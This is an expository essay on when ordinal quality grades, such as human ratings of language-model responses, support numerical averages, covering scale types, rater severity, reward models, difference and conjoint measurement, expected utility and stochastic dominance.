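# Ordinal quality grades: when they carry numerical meaning and when individual scores can be recovered

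## Grades, merit and the numbers attached to grades

An ordinal grade is a label from a short ordered list, such as poor, fair and good. Teachers grade essays this way, referees grade manuscripts, and companies that build language models pay people to grade the models' answers. The person grading is the *rater*, and the thing graded is the *item*, such as one model response to one prompt. Raters intend their grades to report the item's *merit*, or quality. Most people who use grades assume that merit varies continuously, even though there are only a few labels. Analysts commonly replace the labels with whole numbers and average them.

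Suppose that many raters grade two responses, A and B, with these results.

| Response | Poor | Fair | Good | Mean, coding the grades 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 |

A and B have the same average only because the analyst coded the raters' grades of poor, fair and good as 1, 2 and 3, which makes the step from poor to fair equal to the step from fair to good. B has more good grades than A and also more poor ones, so any other spacing would break the tie. A larger panel would estimate the percentages more precisely but leave the value of each step as uncertain as before. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of leaderboards that average ordinal scores of language models, and classes the practice as a modelling error that more data cannot fix.

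### Ordinal and cardinal scales

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members remained about as divided as before. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) suggested that they disagreed over the meaning of the word "measurement". There are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how one can change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Statisticians now call such changes permissible or admissible transformations (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996).

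The numbers on an *ordinal scale* represent only order, so each x can be replaced by f(x) for any increasing function f, meaning one where f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives the example of a satisfaction question with answers coded 1 to 5, which could equally be coded 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, or A to E, without losing information.

On an *interval scale*, also called a *cardinal* scale, only changes of the form

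$$x' = ax + b, \quad a > 0$$

are permissible. The zero and the unit are conventions, but differences can be compared, because a ratio of two differences comes out the same whatever a and b are. Temperature is the standard case. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and it still does in Fahrenheit. It makes no sense, though, to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. (A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well and leaves only the unit free.)

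Comparisons of means are valid on an interval scale. If every number x becomes ax + b, with a positive, every mean m becomes am + b, and the higher of two means stays higher. An arbitrary increasing function can reverse their order, because it can stretch some steps more than others, and the mean of the transformed numbers is not in general the transformed mean. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, show this with sparkling wine, which European rules sort into seven ordered classes by sugar content. One winery makes two bottles of extra brut and one each of brut, extra dry and sec. Another makes three of pas dosé, the driest class, one of brut and one of demi-sec. When each class is coded by its maximum sugar in grams per litre, the first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the codes keeps the classes in order but gives the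 second winery the higher mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The median is brut for the first winery and pas dosé for the second under either coding.

Ferrante and colleagues, who study search engine evaluation, call a statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. When grades are ordinal, "A and B both have a median grade of fair" is meaningful, but "A and B have the same mean grade" is not.

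Stevens wrote that means of ordinal codes are in error to the extent that the successive steps are unequal, but he allowed them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they had often led to fruitful results. Researchers have relied on that allowance ever since. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Of 257 tests that compared several groups or factors, 131 used averages of the ordinal data, while only ten analyses in the whole sample used regression models designed for ordered categories. Whether this matters has been disputed for nearly a century, and Syiem and Velloso take no side on questionnaires that sum many answers. For single questions with a few ordered answers, which is what a grade is, they find wide agreement that treating the answers as evenly spaced numbers is wrong.

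There is still a respectable case for turning labels into numbers. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, a reply to Ferrante and colleagues, Moffat (2022) argues that the conversion is valid whenever there is an outside reason for each number. He imagines a university with four ranks of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal, but the provost can average the salaries of ten professors and get $825, a figure nobody would dispute. The uneven spacing of the four salaries doesn't matter.

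This seems right, and it pinpoints the trouble with A and B. The payroll gives each rank a value in dollars, so the average is an average of dollars. If a company paid a known bonus for each grade, it could average the bonuses in the same way. But nothing like a payroll sets values for merit. The codes 1, 2 and 3 are used because they are the first three whole numbers, and Moffat's argument doesn't support them without a reason to think that fair lies halfway between poor and good in merit. One of his examples gives documents graded for relevance the values 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, in units of usefulness to the person searching. These values may be better than equal steps, but someone has to judge that they are, and the average depends on how good that judgment is.

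### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who argue about averaging grades tend to confuse four separate questions. The same questions arise for surveys that ask respondents to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and in both cases people often treat a good answer to one as an answer to the rest.

One question is whether merit has magnitudes at all. If it does, then "B is better than A by more than A is better than C" is either true or false, even if nobody can tell which. The merit of a chatbot's answer may not have magnitudes. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, describes how a single number comes to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Each of these might come in degrees without any fixed rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. The lecture also mentions that preferences among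 complex options can be intransitive, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Assigning one number to each item cannot reproduce such a cycle, even as an ordering. If merit has no magnitudes, no coding of the grades is correct, and better data would not reveal a correct one. Magnitudes may be more plausible for a narrow quality such as factual accuracy than for overall quality.

Even if merit has magnitudes, a single rater's grades may not be evenly spaced. The level of merit at which a rater moves from one grade to the next is a *threshold*. Suppose merit runs from 0 to 100, and a rater starts using fair at 30 and good at 80. Fair then covers 50 points and good only 20, so the typical fair response need not lie halfway between the typical poor one and the typical good one. Many teachers grade like this, keeping the top mark for exceptional work. This practice is neither careless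 nor inconsistent, but it means that the evenly spaced codes 1, 2, 3 can misrepresent the differences in merit between grades.

A rater may also apply the grades differently over time. After reading forty weak responses in a row, a rater may call the next passable one good. If the rater always sees A early in the day and B late, a drift in standards will look like a difference between A and B.

Raters may differ in how they use the grades. A rater's *severity* is the tendency to give lower grades than other raters do to items of the same merit. Differences in severity do little harm when every rater grades every item, or when raters are assigned at random, because each item then gets roughly the same mix of strict and lenient raters. They do a lot of harm when one item happens to get strict raters and another gets lenient ones. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns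 that on leaderboards, a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better model with a strict one.

These questions can have different answers for the same panel. An employer might train a hundred raters so thoroughly that they always move to fair at 30 and to good at 80. The raters would agree with one another and with their own past grades, but coding the grades as equal steps would still be wrong. Conversely, raters might all space the grades evenly, with steps of the same size, but some might start the scale ten points higher than others. It would then be fair to compare the differences they report but not the grades themselves. High agreement among raters, which projects often publish as a sign of quality, therefore mainly shows whether raters use the grades alike and gives hardly any information about the spacing.

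Merit either has magnitudes or lacks them, but the other conditions (even spacing, steadiness and agreement among raters) can be slightly off. A small enough departure may not change any conclusion people care about. But A and B tie exactly, so a slight unevenness in the spacing is enough to put one of them ahead.

### What "individual score" can mean

People who want the individual scores behind a set of grades may want any of three quantities. The first is the merit of the item. Response A has the same merit whoever reads it, and prize committees and people who build leaderboards try to estimate something of this kind.

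The *rater's score*, by contrast, is the unobserved number, on one rater's own scale, that led the rater to give an item its grade. A student who contests one examiner's mark is disputing a rater's score. Two people who both grade item A fair may have had different impressions, one hesitating between fair and good and the other between fair and poor. On the scale above, their scores might be 75 and 35. The recorded grade shows only that each score fell between two thresholds.

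The last numbers, severity and thresholds, describe the rater and carry over from item to item. A manager who wants to retrain the harshest graders, or to correct for them, needs these numbers.

A statistical model can estimate an item's place on a scale and a rater's strictness without recovering the rater's own score for that item. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) analyse 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people judged for hatefulness using ten questions. Their threshold model gives every comment a hatefulness score, every rater a severity, and every step between neighbouring answers a threshold. It can also include language models as raters, and the nine that Sachdeva and Boudol tried differed systematically from human raters in severity. The model does not estimate a number for one rater's impression of one comment, only the probability that the rater would give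 each answer.

### Reward models and graded comparisons

Much of the current interest in grades comes from the training of language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgments to give each response a number, its reward, which developers then use to train another model or to pick out its best outputs. The usual way to get from judgments to numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, for a prompt x, to be

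$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where r is the reward. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of about 1.1 means that the better response wins three times in four, and a lead of about 2.2 means nine times in ten. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) small on average over the recorded choices. Only differences enter, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt changes nothing. The size of a difference comes entirely from how often people choose one response over the other, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that this frequency is a poor guide to how much the improvement matters. A corrected comma and a corrected drug dose might each win nine comparisons in ten, and would then get the same lead in reward.

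Raters can grade each response separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" through "slightly better" to "B is much better". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as the common practice, and notes that developers who collect the strength of a preference often discard it and keep only the winner. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first graded each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then judged which response in each pair was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call the pair equal. The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But among pairs with identical helpfulness grades, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of cases, so responses with the same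 grade can differ considerably in merit. Comparisons reveal some of these differences, but "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are also ordered labels, and someone still has to decide how far apart they are. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, tried setting the values by hand, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

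## Conditions under which grades determine a numerical scale

A rater who grades a set of responses puts them in a *weak order*, meaning that of any two responses, one is at least as good as the other, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If the number of grades is finite, we can always assign numbers that reproduce this order. One method, which uses only the order, is to give each grade the number of grades that are no better than it, including itself, so poor, fair and good get the familiar codes 1, 2 and 3.

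In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes distinguish whether suitable numbers exist from how much freedom remains in choosing them. For a finite order, suitable numbers always exist, but the choice is so free that Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement". For example, if the grades are poor, fair, good and excellent, with poor set to 0 and excellent to 1, then fair and good can lie anywhere in between as long as good is higher.

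Squaring the codes for sparkling wine changed them drastically, but small changes can also alter a ranking. *How to score alternatives when criteria are scored on an ordinal scale* (Grabisch, 2008) gives the example of three students graded from A (best) to E in three subjects. The last four columns show their averages under four ways of coding A, B, C and D, with E always 0.

| Student | Maths | Economics | Language | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 | 10, 7, 5, 2 | 10, 6, 5, 2 | 10, 6, 4, 2 |
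|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A | C | C | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Student 2 | B | B | B | 7.5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Student 3 | D | B | A | 6.67 | 6.33 | 6 | 6 |

All four rankings are different. Student 2 leads when B is worth 7 or more, student 1 leads in the next column, and everybody ties in the last one.

To narrow down the spacing, a rater has to judge more than which of two items is better, and an analyst has to decide how numbers will represent those judgments. Suppes points out in *Measurement Problems of Theory and Application* that one can map any finite set of judgments into numbers with some arbitrary relation among them. The mapping is interesting only if one specifies the numerical relation in advance, for instance that a larger difference represents a larger improvement.

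### Comparing steps

Suppose that a rater can say whether the improvement from response b to response a is at least as large as the improvement from d to c. Write this judgment as ab ≿ cd, with ≻ for strictly larger and ∼ for equal. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) describes it as a comparison of the "strength of the improvement". The aim is to find a function u for which

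$$ab \succsim cd \iff u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d).$$

In the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave five axioms that together guarantee that such a function exists. They called a set of judgments that satisfies the axioms an *algebraic difference structure*.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Order | ≿ is a weak order on pairs | The rater can rank all steps by size, with ties |
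| Reversal | If ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba | Steps down rank in the opposite order to steps up |
| Chaining | If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ | Two larger steps, end to end, make a larger total |
| Solvability | If ab ≿ cd ≿ aa, there are x and y with ax ∼ cd ∼ yb | One can mark off a smaller step inside a larger one, from either end |
| Archimedean condition | No infinite standard sequence is strictly bounded | Enough equal steps will pass any given item |

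A *standard sequence* is a series of items, each the same distance above the last. Luce and Suppes compare it to the centimetre marks on a ruler. We can place fair between poor and excellent by choosing a small step as the unit and counting how many steps each distance takes. If it takes 40 steps to get from poor to fair and 100 from poor to excellent, fair lies at about 0.4, and a smaller unit gives a closer figure. Solvability ensures that there is an item at every step, and the Archimedean condition ensures that the counts are finite. The resulting u is unique except for its zero and unit, so it is an interval scale. Suppes and Winet had obtained the same uniqueness result in 1955 with eleven axioms, according to *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023).

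A handful of grades almost never satisfies solvability. Suppose a rater thinks the step from poor to fair is larger than the step from good to excellent. Solvability then requires a grade below fair by exactly the smaller step, which would fall between poor and fair, where there is no grade. The same argument applies to any two unequal steps between neighbouring grades, so a finite list of grades satisfies the axiom only when all its steps are equal. This difficulty doesn't arise in much of economics. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), for example, relies on the theorem of Krantz and his co-authors for outcomes that fill a continuous interval, so there is an outcome at every point.

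Ferrante and colleagues go further and make equal spacing part of the definition of an interval scale. This is too strict, because Moffat's four professorial salaries are unevenly spaced but their differences are still comparable. The ruler construction requires solvability. Without it, u may still exist, but the judgments usually do not fully determine the relative spacing of its values.

The simplest case has three items. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) compares the values 10, 6 and 0 with the values 10, 7 and 0. In both, the middle value is further from 0 than from 10, so a rater who reports only this reveals that the middle item's value is above 5, but not its exact value.

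With four grades the bounds become more interesting. Set poor at 0 and excellent at 1, and call the values of fair and good f and g. The three steps are f, g − f and 1 − g, and they add up to 1. Suppose that the rater finds each step up smaller than the last:

$$f > g-f > 1-g.$$

The three steps are unequal and add up to 1, so the largest must exceed 1/3 and the smallest must be less than 1/3. Fair therefore lies above 1/3 and good above 2/3. Suppose the rater adds that the step from poor to fair is smaller than the other two steps together. Then f < 1 − f, so fair lies below 1/2. Good can still lie anywhere between 2/3 and 1, but its range depends on the value of fair. If fair is 0.4, for instance, good must lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

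The pairs (f, g) that respect the order of the grades form a triangle when plotted. Ranking the three steps leaves a sixth of the triangle's area, and the extra judgment leaves a twenty-fourth. A few comparisons therefore rule out most pairs, and the choice among the rest may not affect the decision. For example, if one chatbot gets fair on both of two prompts and another gets poor on one and excellent on the other, their averages are f and 1/2. The ranking of the steps doesn't determine which average is higher, but the extra judgment implies that the second chatbot's is.

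Judgments that two steps are exactly equal narrow the possible scales further. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many such judgments are enough to make the spacing of a finite list unique. Each independent equality supplies one equation, so fixing the relative sizes of n steps takes n − 1 of them. For example, if the step from poor to fair equals the other two together, and those two equal each other, then on a scale from 0 to 1 fair is 1/2 and good is 3/4. These values are unevenly spaced but as definite as any that solvability could provide. However, a rater who calls two steps equal may mean only that neither seems clearly larger, and taking such answers literally will give a misleadingly exact result.

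This route requires the rater to compare improvements, which is harder than grading. Solvability is the most doubtful axiom because it is false for most lists of grades. One remedy is to compare steps between responses instead of between labels, since there are far more possible responses than grades. Chaining then becomes the axiom to check, because it can fail without the rater noticing.

An ambiguity remains even if every axiom holds. When differences of u fit the rater's judgments, ratios of $e^u$ fit them equally well, because $e^{u(a)}/e^{u(b)} = e^{u(a)-u(b)}$. If three items have u values of 0, 1 and 2, the middle item is halfway between the others. On the exponential scale their values are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the middle item is much nearer the bottom. Comparing steps cannot show which scale measures merit. We have to decide that "equally large steps" means equal differences,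 as most people would assume. *On the notion of measurable utility* finds that such scales in economics have long lacked conceptual precision and have persistently failed in applications.

### Judgments that no numbers can represent

A rater's comparisons of the steps between grades can contradict one another even when each is reasonable by itself. Suppose a rater says that the step from poor to fair is larger than the step from good to excellent, and also that the distance from fair to excellent is larger than the distance from poor to good. Both distances include the step from fair to good, so the second judgment implies that the step from good to excellent is larger than the step from poor to fair. This contradicts the first judgment, so no assignment of numbers to the grades can satisfy both.

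Checking the judgments two at a time is not enough. Put a grade called very good between good and excellent, which makes four steps, with sizes d₁ to d₄ from the bottom up. A rater might judge that

$$d_1 > d_3, \qquad d_2 > d_4, \qquad d_3 + d_4 > d_1 + d_2.$$

Any two of these can be true together. All three cannot, since adding them up puts the same total on both sides of a strict inequality. (This is a violation of chaining.)

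Dana Scott found the general test for finite cases in 1964. Take any list of the rater's judgments, with repeats allowed if necessary:

$$a_1b_1 \succsim c_1d_1, \quad a_2b_2 \succsim c_2d_2, \quad \ldots, \quad a_nb_n \succsim c_nd_n.$$

Suppose the items a₁ to aₙ together with d₁ to dₙ are the same as the items b₁ to bₙ together with c₁ to cₙ, apart from their order. Then adding the corresponding inequalities cancels every value, so none of the judgments can be strict. If the rater has compared all the steps, and no such list of judgments contains a strict one, numbers exist that represent the whole set.

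*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains why this works. Each judgment is a linear inequality in the unknown values. A list of judgments that cancels and still contains a strict judgment proves that the inequalities have no solution, and by a standard result of linear algebra, every insoluble system has such a list. A computer can look for a solution by linear programming, even if the rater has compared only some of the steps. When the judgments are consistent, the same program can find the lowest and highest value that each grade could have. When they conflict, the list shows which judgments clash, so the rater can reconsider them.

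The lists to check can be arbitrarily long. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, had already shown that no finite set of simple universal axioms like chaining is satisfied by exactly those finite sets of step judgments that numbers can represent. A short questionnaire that tests reversal and chaining can therefore show that a rater is inconsistent, but passing it does not prove that the rater's judgments fit a numerical scale.

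### Blank cards between levels

The *deck-of-cards method*, which dates from work by Simos in 1990 on the weights of criteria, is quicker than comparing every pair of steps. A person arranges cards for the items from worst to best and puts blank cards between neighbouring levels, with more blanks for a larger gap. If there are e blank cards between two neighbouring levels, they represent a distance of e + 1 units.

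Suppose that a rater puts three blank cards between poor and fair, two between fair and good, and one between good and excellent. The steps are 4, 3 and 2 units, or 9 in all. With poor at 0 and excellent at 1, fair is 4/9, or about 0.44, and good is 7/9, or about 0.78. These exact values satisfy all the comparisons in the four-grade example above, which gave only ranges.

All the extra information in that answer comes from assuming that each card is worth the same wherever it is placed. The rater has to build a standard sequence by feel, and the procedure doesn't check that its steps are equal. Luce and Suppes make the same complaint about Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, who built scales of sensation by counting just noticeable differences and assumed without proof that these were equal steps. The extra unit also causes a problem, because each gap counts as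 one more than its number of blank cards. A rater who doubles the blanks to six, four and two to stress the gaps therefore moves fair from 0.44 to 0.47 and good from 0.78 to 0.80, although the proportions between the numbers of blanks are the same.

More recent versions use the cards to learn how a person weighs several criteria. The person sorts a few reference items and places the blank cards. A linear program then finds a value function that adds up a contribution from each criterion and makes the items' values as nearly proportional to their card positions as possible. The function can then score items the person never saw. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, object that this method treats the answers as hard constraints, ignores how confident the person was, and has no good way to combine conflicting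 answers from different days.

The probabilistic version treats the number of blank cards only as an ordered response whose likelihood depends on the underlying difference in value. The model estimates how each person turns strength of preference into cards. It gives every possible answer some probability, so a contradictory answer shifts the estimates without making the problem insoluble. The person can work through a few items in each of several short sessions, with each session starting from the previous one's estimates. In simulations with 768 configurations, accuracy rose with the number of sessions. The cards added significant information over knowing only which item was better, and both new algorithms outperformed the older methods in the single-session case, where all the methods could run.

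This drops the assumption that equal numbers of cards mean equal steps, which was the weakest part of the method. However, Grillo and Zappalà now need a statistical model of how people answer. They in effect treat the cards as a second set of grades, for differences, and must estimate the spacing of these grades too. Tests on simulated decision makers can show that their algorithms recover the correct values when such values exist, but finding out whether human raters have stable step sizes to express in cards requires data from real people.

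### Trading one criterion against another

Some projects have raters grade several qualities of each response, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2. This makes it possible to measure the steps between grades without asking anyone to compare those steps. The theory behind this is *additive conjoint measurement*, which Debreu published for economists in 1960 and Luce and Tukey published independently for psychologists in 1964.

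Suppose responses are graded on accuracy and clarity, so that (good, poor) means good accuracy and poor clarity. Suppose also that a rater who judges responses as a whole is indifferent between (good, poor) and (fair, fair), and between (fair, poor) and (poor, fair). Then a rise in clarity from poor to fair exactly offsets a fall in accuracy from good to fair, and also a fall from fair to poor. If the two criteria contribute separately to merit, the two steps in accuracy must be equal, because each is offset by the same step in clarity.

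In general, the aim is to find functions φ for accuracy and ψ for clarity such that

$$(a,x) \succsim (b,y) \iff \varphi(a)+\psi(x) \ge \varphi(b)+\psi(y).$$

When the axioms hold, each function is fixed up to its own zero and a unit that both share. As with steps, the axioms include a weak order, some form of solvability and an Archimedean condition. They also include *independence*: if better accuracy improves a response at one level of clarity, it does so at every level. Independence sounds like all that an additive rule should need, but it isn't. The remaining requirement is *double cancellation*:

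$$\text{if } (a,y) \succsim (b,x) \text{ and } (b,z) \succsim (c,y), \text{ then } (a,z) \succsim (c,x).$$

This follows from adding the two inequalities for φ and ψ, because φ(b) and ψ(y) then appear on both sides and cancel. Luce and Suppes use a version called the Thomsen condition, which replaces ≿ with indifference, and note that with three or more criteria it follows from a suitably general form of independence.

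The following ranking of nine kinds of response, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), satisfies independence but not double cancellation.

| | Poor clarity | Fair clarity | Good clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fair accuracy | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Good accuracy | 5 | 7 | 9 |

This rater prefers (poor, fair) to (fair, poor), so the lower step in clarity outweighs the lower step in accuracy. The rater also prefers (fair, good) to (good, fair), so the upper step in clarity outweighs the upper step in accuracy. If the grades had values that added, the full range of clarity would then outweigh the full range of accuracy, but the rater prefers (good, poor) to (poor, good). These preferences can be reasonable, because a person can value clear writing in most trade-offs and still think that a clear but false text is worse than an unclear but true one. But no values for the grades, however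 unevenly spaced, have sums that reproduce this ranking.

Coarse grades cause problems even for people who do not want numbers. Grabisch asks when each item can be given an overall grade that matches a person's ranking and lies within the range of the item's grades on the separate criteria. He calls any such rule a mean, although it involves no arithmetic. Suppose that four students have grades from 1 to 5 in mathematics and language: (5, 5), (5, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 3). Their teacher ranks them in that order, with the last two tied. The first student must get 5 overall, and the next two can get only 4 or 5. The teacher ranks these three students at different levels but has only two grades for them, so an extra grade is needed between 4 and 5.

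A scale can also have too many grades. A car buyer may think a car graded very bad on both comfort and safety is no worse than one graded bad on both. The overall grades would have to be very bad and bad, so the scale can represent the buyer's indifference only if it merges the two. Grabisch proves that some finite set of added levels and mergers is always enough to represent a person's preferences, provided that the person never ranks one item above another that is at least as good on every criterion. His procedure can show that a list of grades is too coarse or too fine, but it only puts the added levels in order, so it doesn't determine the distances between grades.

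Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, drop the additive assumption. They assume only that an overall score never falls when the score on one criterion rises. They prove that some preferences of this kind do not fit any model that adds up transformed criteria, even one that includes products of criteria and applies an increasing curve to the total. They describe the resulting error as equal to random guessing up to a constant factor, but their proof guarantees only a mean squared error of at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 per cent of the range. The theorem shows that the error never goes away, but its size in practice has to be measured from data.

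Kitch and Shah learn from data a function that rises with every criterion, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum. They set the penalty's strength using held-out reviews. On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the function predicted the overall rating with a squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.245 for a weighted sum. With the other criteria held at three stars, raising service from one star to two greatly increased the predicted overall rating, but raising it from four to five had almost no effect.

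The other main case is ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with 75,859 reviews. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. One step up on a single criterion was worth about 0.4 points of the overall rating when the other criteria were scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points when they were scored 3 or 4. Predictions on held-out reviews were best with no penalty and worst with a pure weighted sum.

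This is strong evidence against a weighted sum of the printed scores. It is weaker evidence against additive conjoint measurement, which allows any increasing curve between the sum and the overall rating. If reviewers added up a paper's merits and then used the upper part of the 0 to 10 scale more freely than the lower part, one step would also be worth more on a strong paper. Kitch and Shah treat the overall ratings as cardinal, but these ratings are also a short list of ordered labels. Ruling out this kind of additive rule would require a pattern in the order alone, like the one in the table of nine responses, and the pattern would have to come from a single reviewer. A function learned from a whole conference mixes people who weigh the criteria differently, and the median review was about 0.8 points away from it.

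Using trade-offs for measurement requires a rater to rank responses whose strengths conflict, and someone to find or write responses with the right combinations of grades. Of the axioms that a rater's rankings can directly contradict, double cancellation seems the most doubtful, because it fails when the trade-off between criteria changes in certain ways from one level to another. Independence is more plausible but also has exceptions. For example, better prose may not improve a medical answer at all if the answer contains a dangerous error.

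### Choosing between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how to get an interval scale from choices under risk. Write (x, p; y) for a gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms, there is a *utility* function U, fixed up to its zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

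$$U(x,p;y) = p\,U(x) + (1-p)\,U(y).$$

Suppose a poor response has utility 0 and an excellent one has utility 1. The rater chooses between a fair response for certain and a gamble that gives an excellent response with probability p and a poor one otherwise, and p is varied until the rater has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.45, the utility of a fair response is 0.45. Repeating the procedure with a good response gives its utility. This works even with only a few grades, because p can vary continuously. Luce and Suppes remark that the theory is a derived form of measurement because it takes these numerical probabilities as given. In 1954 Savage removed that dependence by deriving subjective probabilities from the choices as well.

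The axioms require a weak order over gambles and a form of continuity, in which, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. They also require *independence*, which means that if a person prefers g to h, mixing both with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change the preference. Independence is the doubtful axiom. Suppose that a rater prefers a good response for certain to an 80 per cent chance of an excellent one, with a poor one otherwise. The utility of good is then above 0.8. If both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of good and a 20 per cent chance of excellent, with poor otherwise. Many people now choose the gamble on excellent, which implies a utility for good below 0.8. Maurice Allais drew attention to such choices in the 1950s, and Luce and Suppes describe how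 a long series of psychologists' experiments cast doubt on the axioms and theorists revised them.

A rater who satisfies every axiom may still not have reported merit. Suppose a rater's comparisons of steps put fair halfway between poor and excellent, but the same rater will give up a guaranteed fair response only for a gamble with at least a 70 per cent chance of excellent. The two methods give fair the values 0.5 and 0.7. The values differ because the rater is cautious, which is not a mistake. The gambles alone cannot distinguish this rater from one who is indifferent to risk and thinks the step from poor to fair is much larger than the step from fair to excellent.

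People seem to have separate views about how much better one answer is than another and about how much risk they will accept. One could still make utility a measure of merit by definition, so that "fair is more than halfway up" just means that a person prefers fair to an even chance of excellent or poor. But that definition leaves no way to describe a rater who turns down the gamble only out of caution.

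The appropriate numerical scale depends on its use. Someone choosing between a chatbot whose answers are always of fair quality and one whose answers are sometimes brilliant and sometimes terrible is choosing under risk, and may legitimately be cautious. An examiner grading a finished essay faces no such risk, and so has no reason to let a dislike of risk raise the value of a fair essay. Willingness to pay has a similar flaw as a measure of merit, since it depends on a person's wealth as well as the quality of the work.

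## Comparisons that hold however the grades are spaced

Some items have a higher average grade than others under every possible spacing, so we can rank them without a numerical scale. Responses A and B from the first example are not such a pair. Raters graded A poor, fair and good in 20, 50 and 30 per cent of cases, and B in 30, 30 and 40 per cent. If poor is worth 0, good is worth 1 and fair has some value t in between, the averages are

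$$\text{A: } 0.3+0.5t, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4+0.3t.$$

A leads exactly when t is above 1/2, so someone who thinks a fair response is closer to good than to poor will rank A first, and someone who thinks it is closer to poor will rank B first.

### The dominance rule

We can build up an average grade one step at a time. Every rater contributes at least the value of the lowest grade. Those who chose a higher grade add the first step, those who went past the second grade add the second step, and so on. Suppose the grades have values v₁ < v₂ < … < v_K, and let S_k be the share of raters who put the item above grade k. The average is then

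$$v_1+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,S_k,$$

and the lead of one item over another is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,\big(S_k^{A}-S_k^{B}\big).$$

A has a higher average than B under every increasing coding if and only if A's share above every cut between neighbouring grades is at least as large as B's, and larger above at least one. Statisticians call this condition *first-order stochastic dominance*. It is sufficient because the steps are all positive, so a larger share above any cut raises A's average relative to B's. If B has the larger share above even one cut, an analyst can make the step at that cut large enough to outweigh all the others, which gives B the higher average.

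The table applies the rule to A, B and a third response, C, which raters graded poor in 10 per cent of cases, fair in 50 per cent and good in 40 per cent.

| Response | Fair or better | Good |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 40% |

A is ahead of B at the first cut and behind at the second, so their distributions cross and neither dominates. C dominates both, so it leads both for any t, but dominance usually doesn't determine the size of a lead. C leads A by a tenth of the distance from poor to good for any t, but it leads B by 0.2t, which could be anything from almost nothing to a fifth of that distance.

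In a poll before the French presidential election of 2012, voters graded each candidate on a seven-grade scale from "outstanding" to "to reject". In the 737 ballots analysed in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017), François Hollande was ahead of Nicolas Sarkozy at all six cuts, so no coding could give Sarkozy the higher average. This doesn't imply that most voters preferred Hollande. Balinski and Laraki show that the same totals could have come from an electorate in which about 60 per cent graded Sarkozy higher and 26 per cent graded Hollande higher, if Sarkozy's supporters preferred him by only a grade or two and most of Hollande's preferred him by several. Sarkozy would then win a vote between the two despite his lower average.

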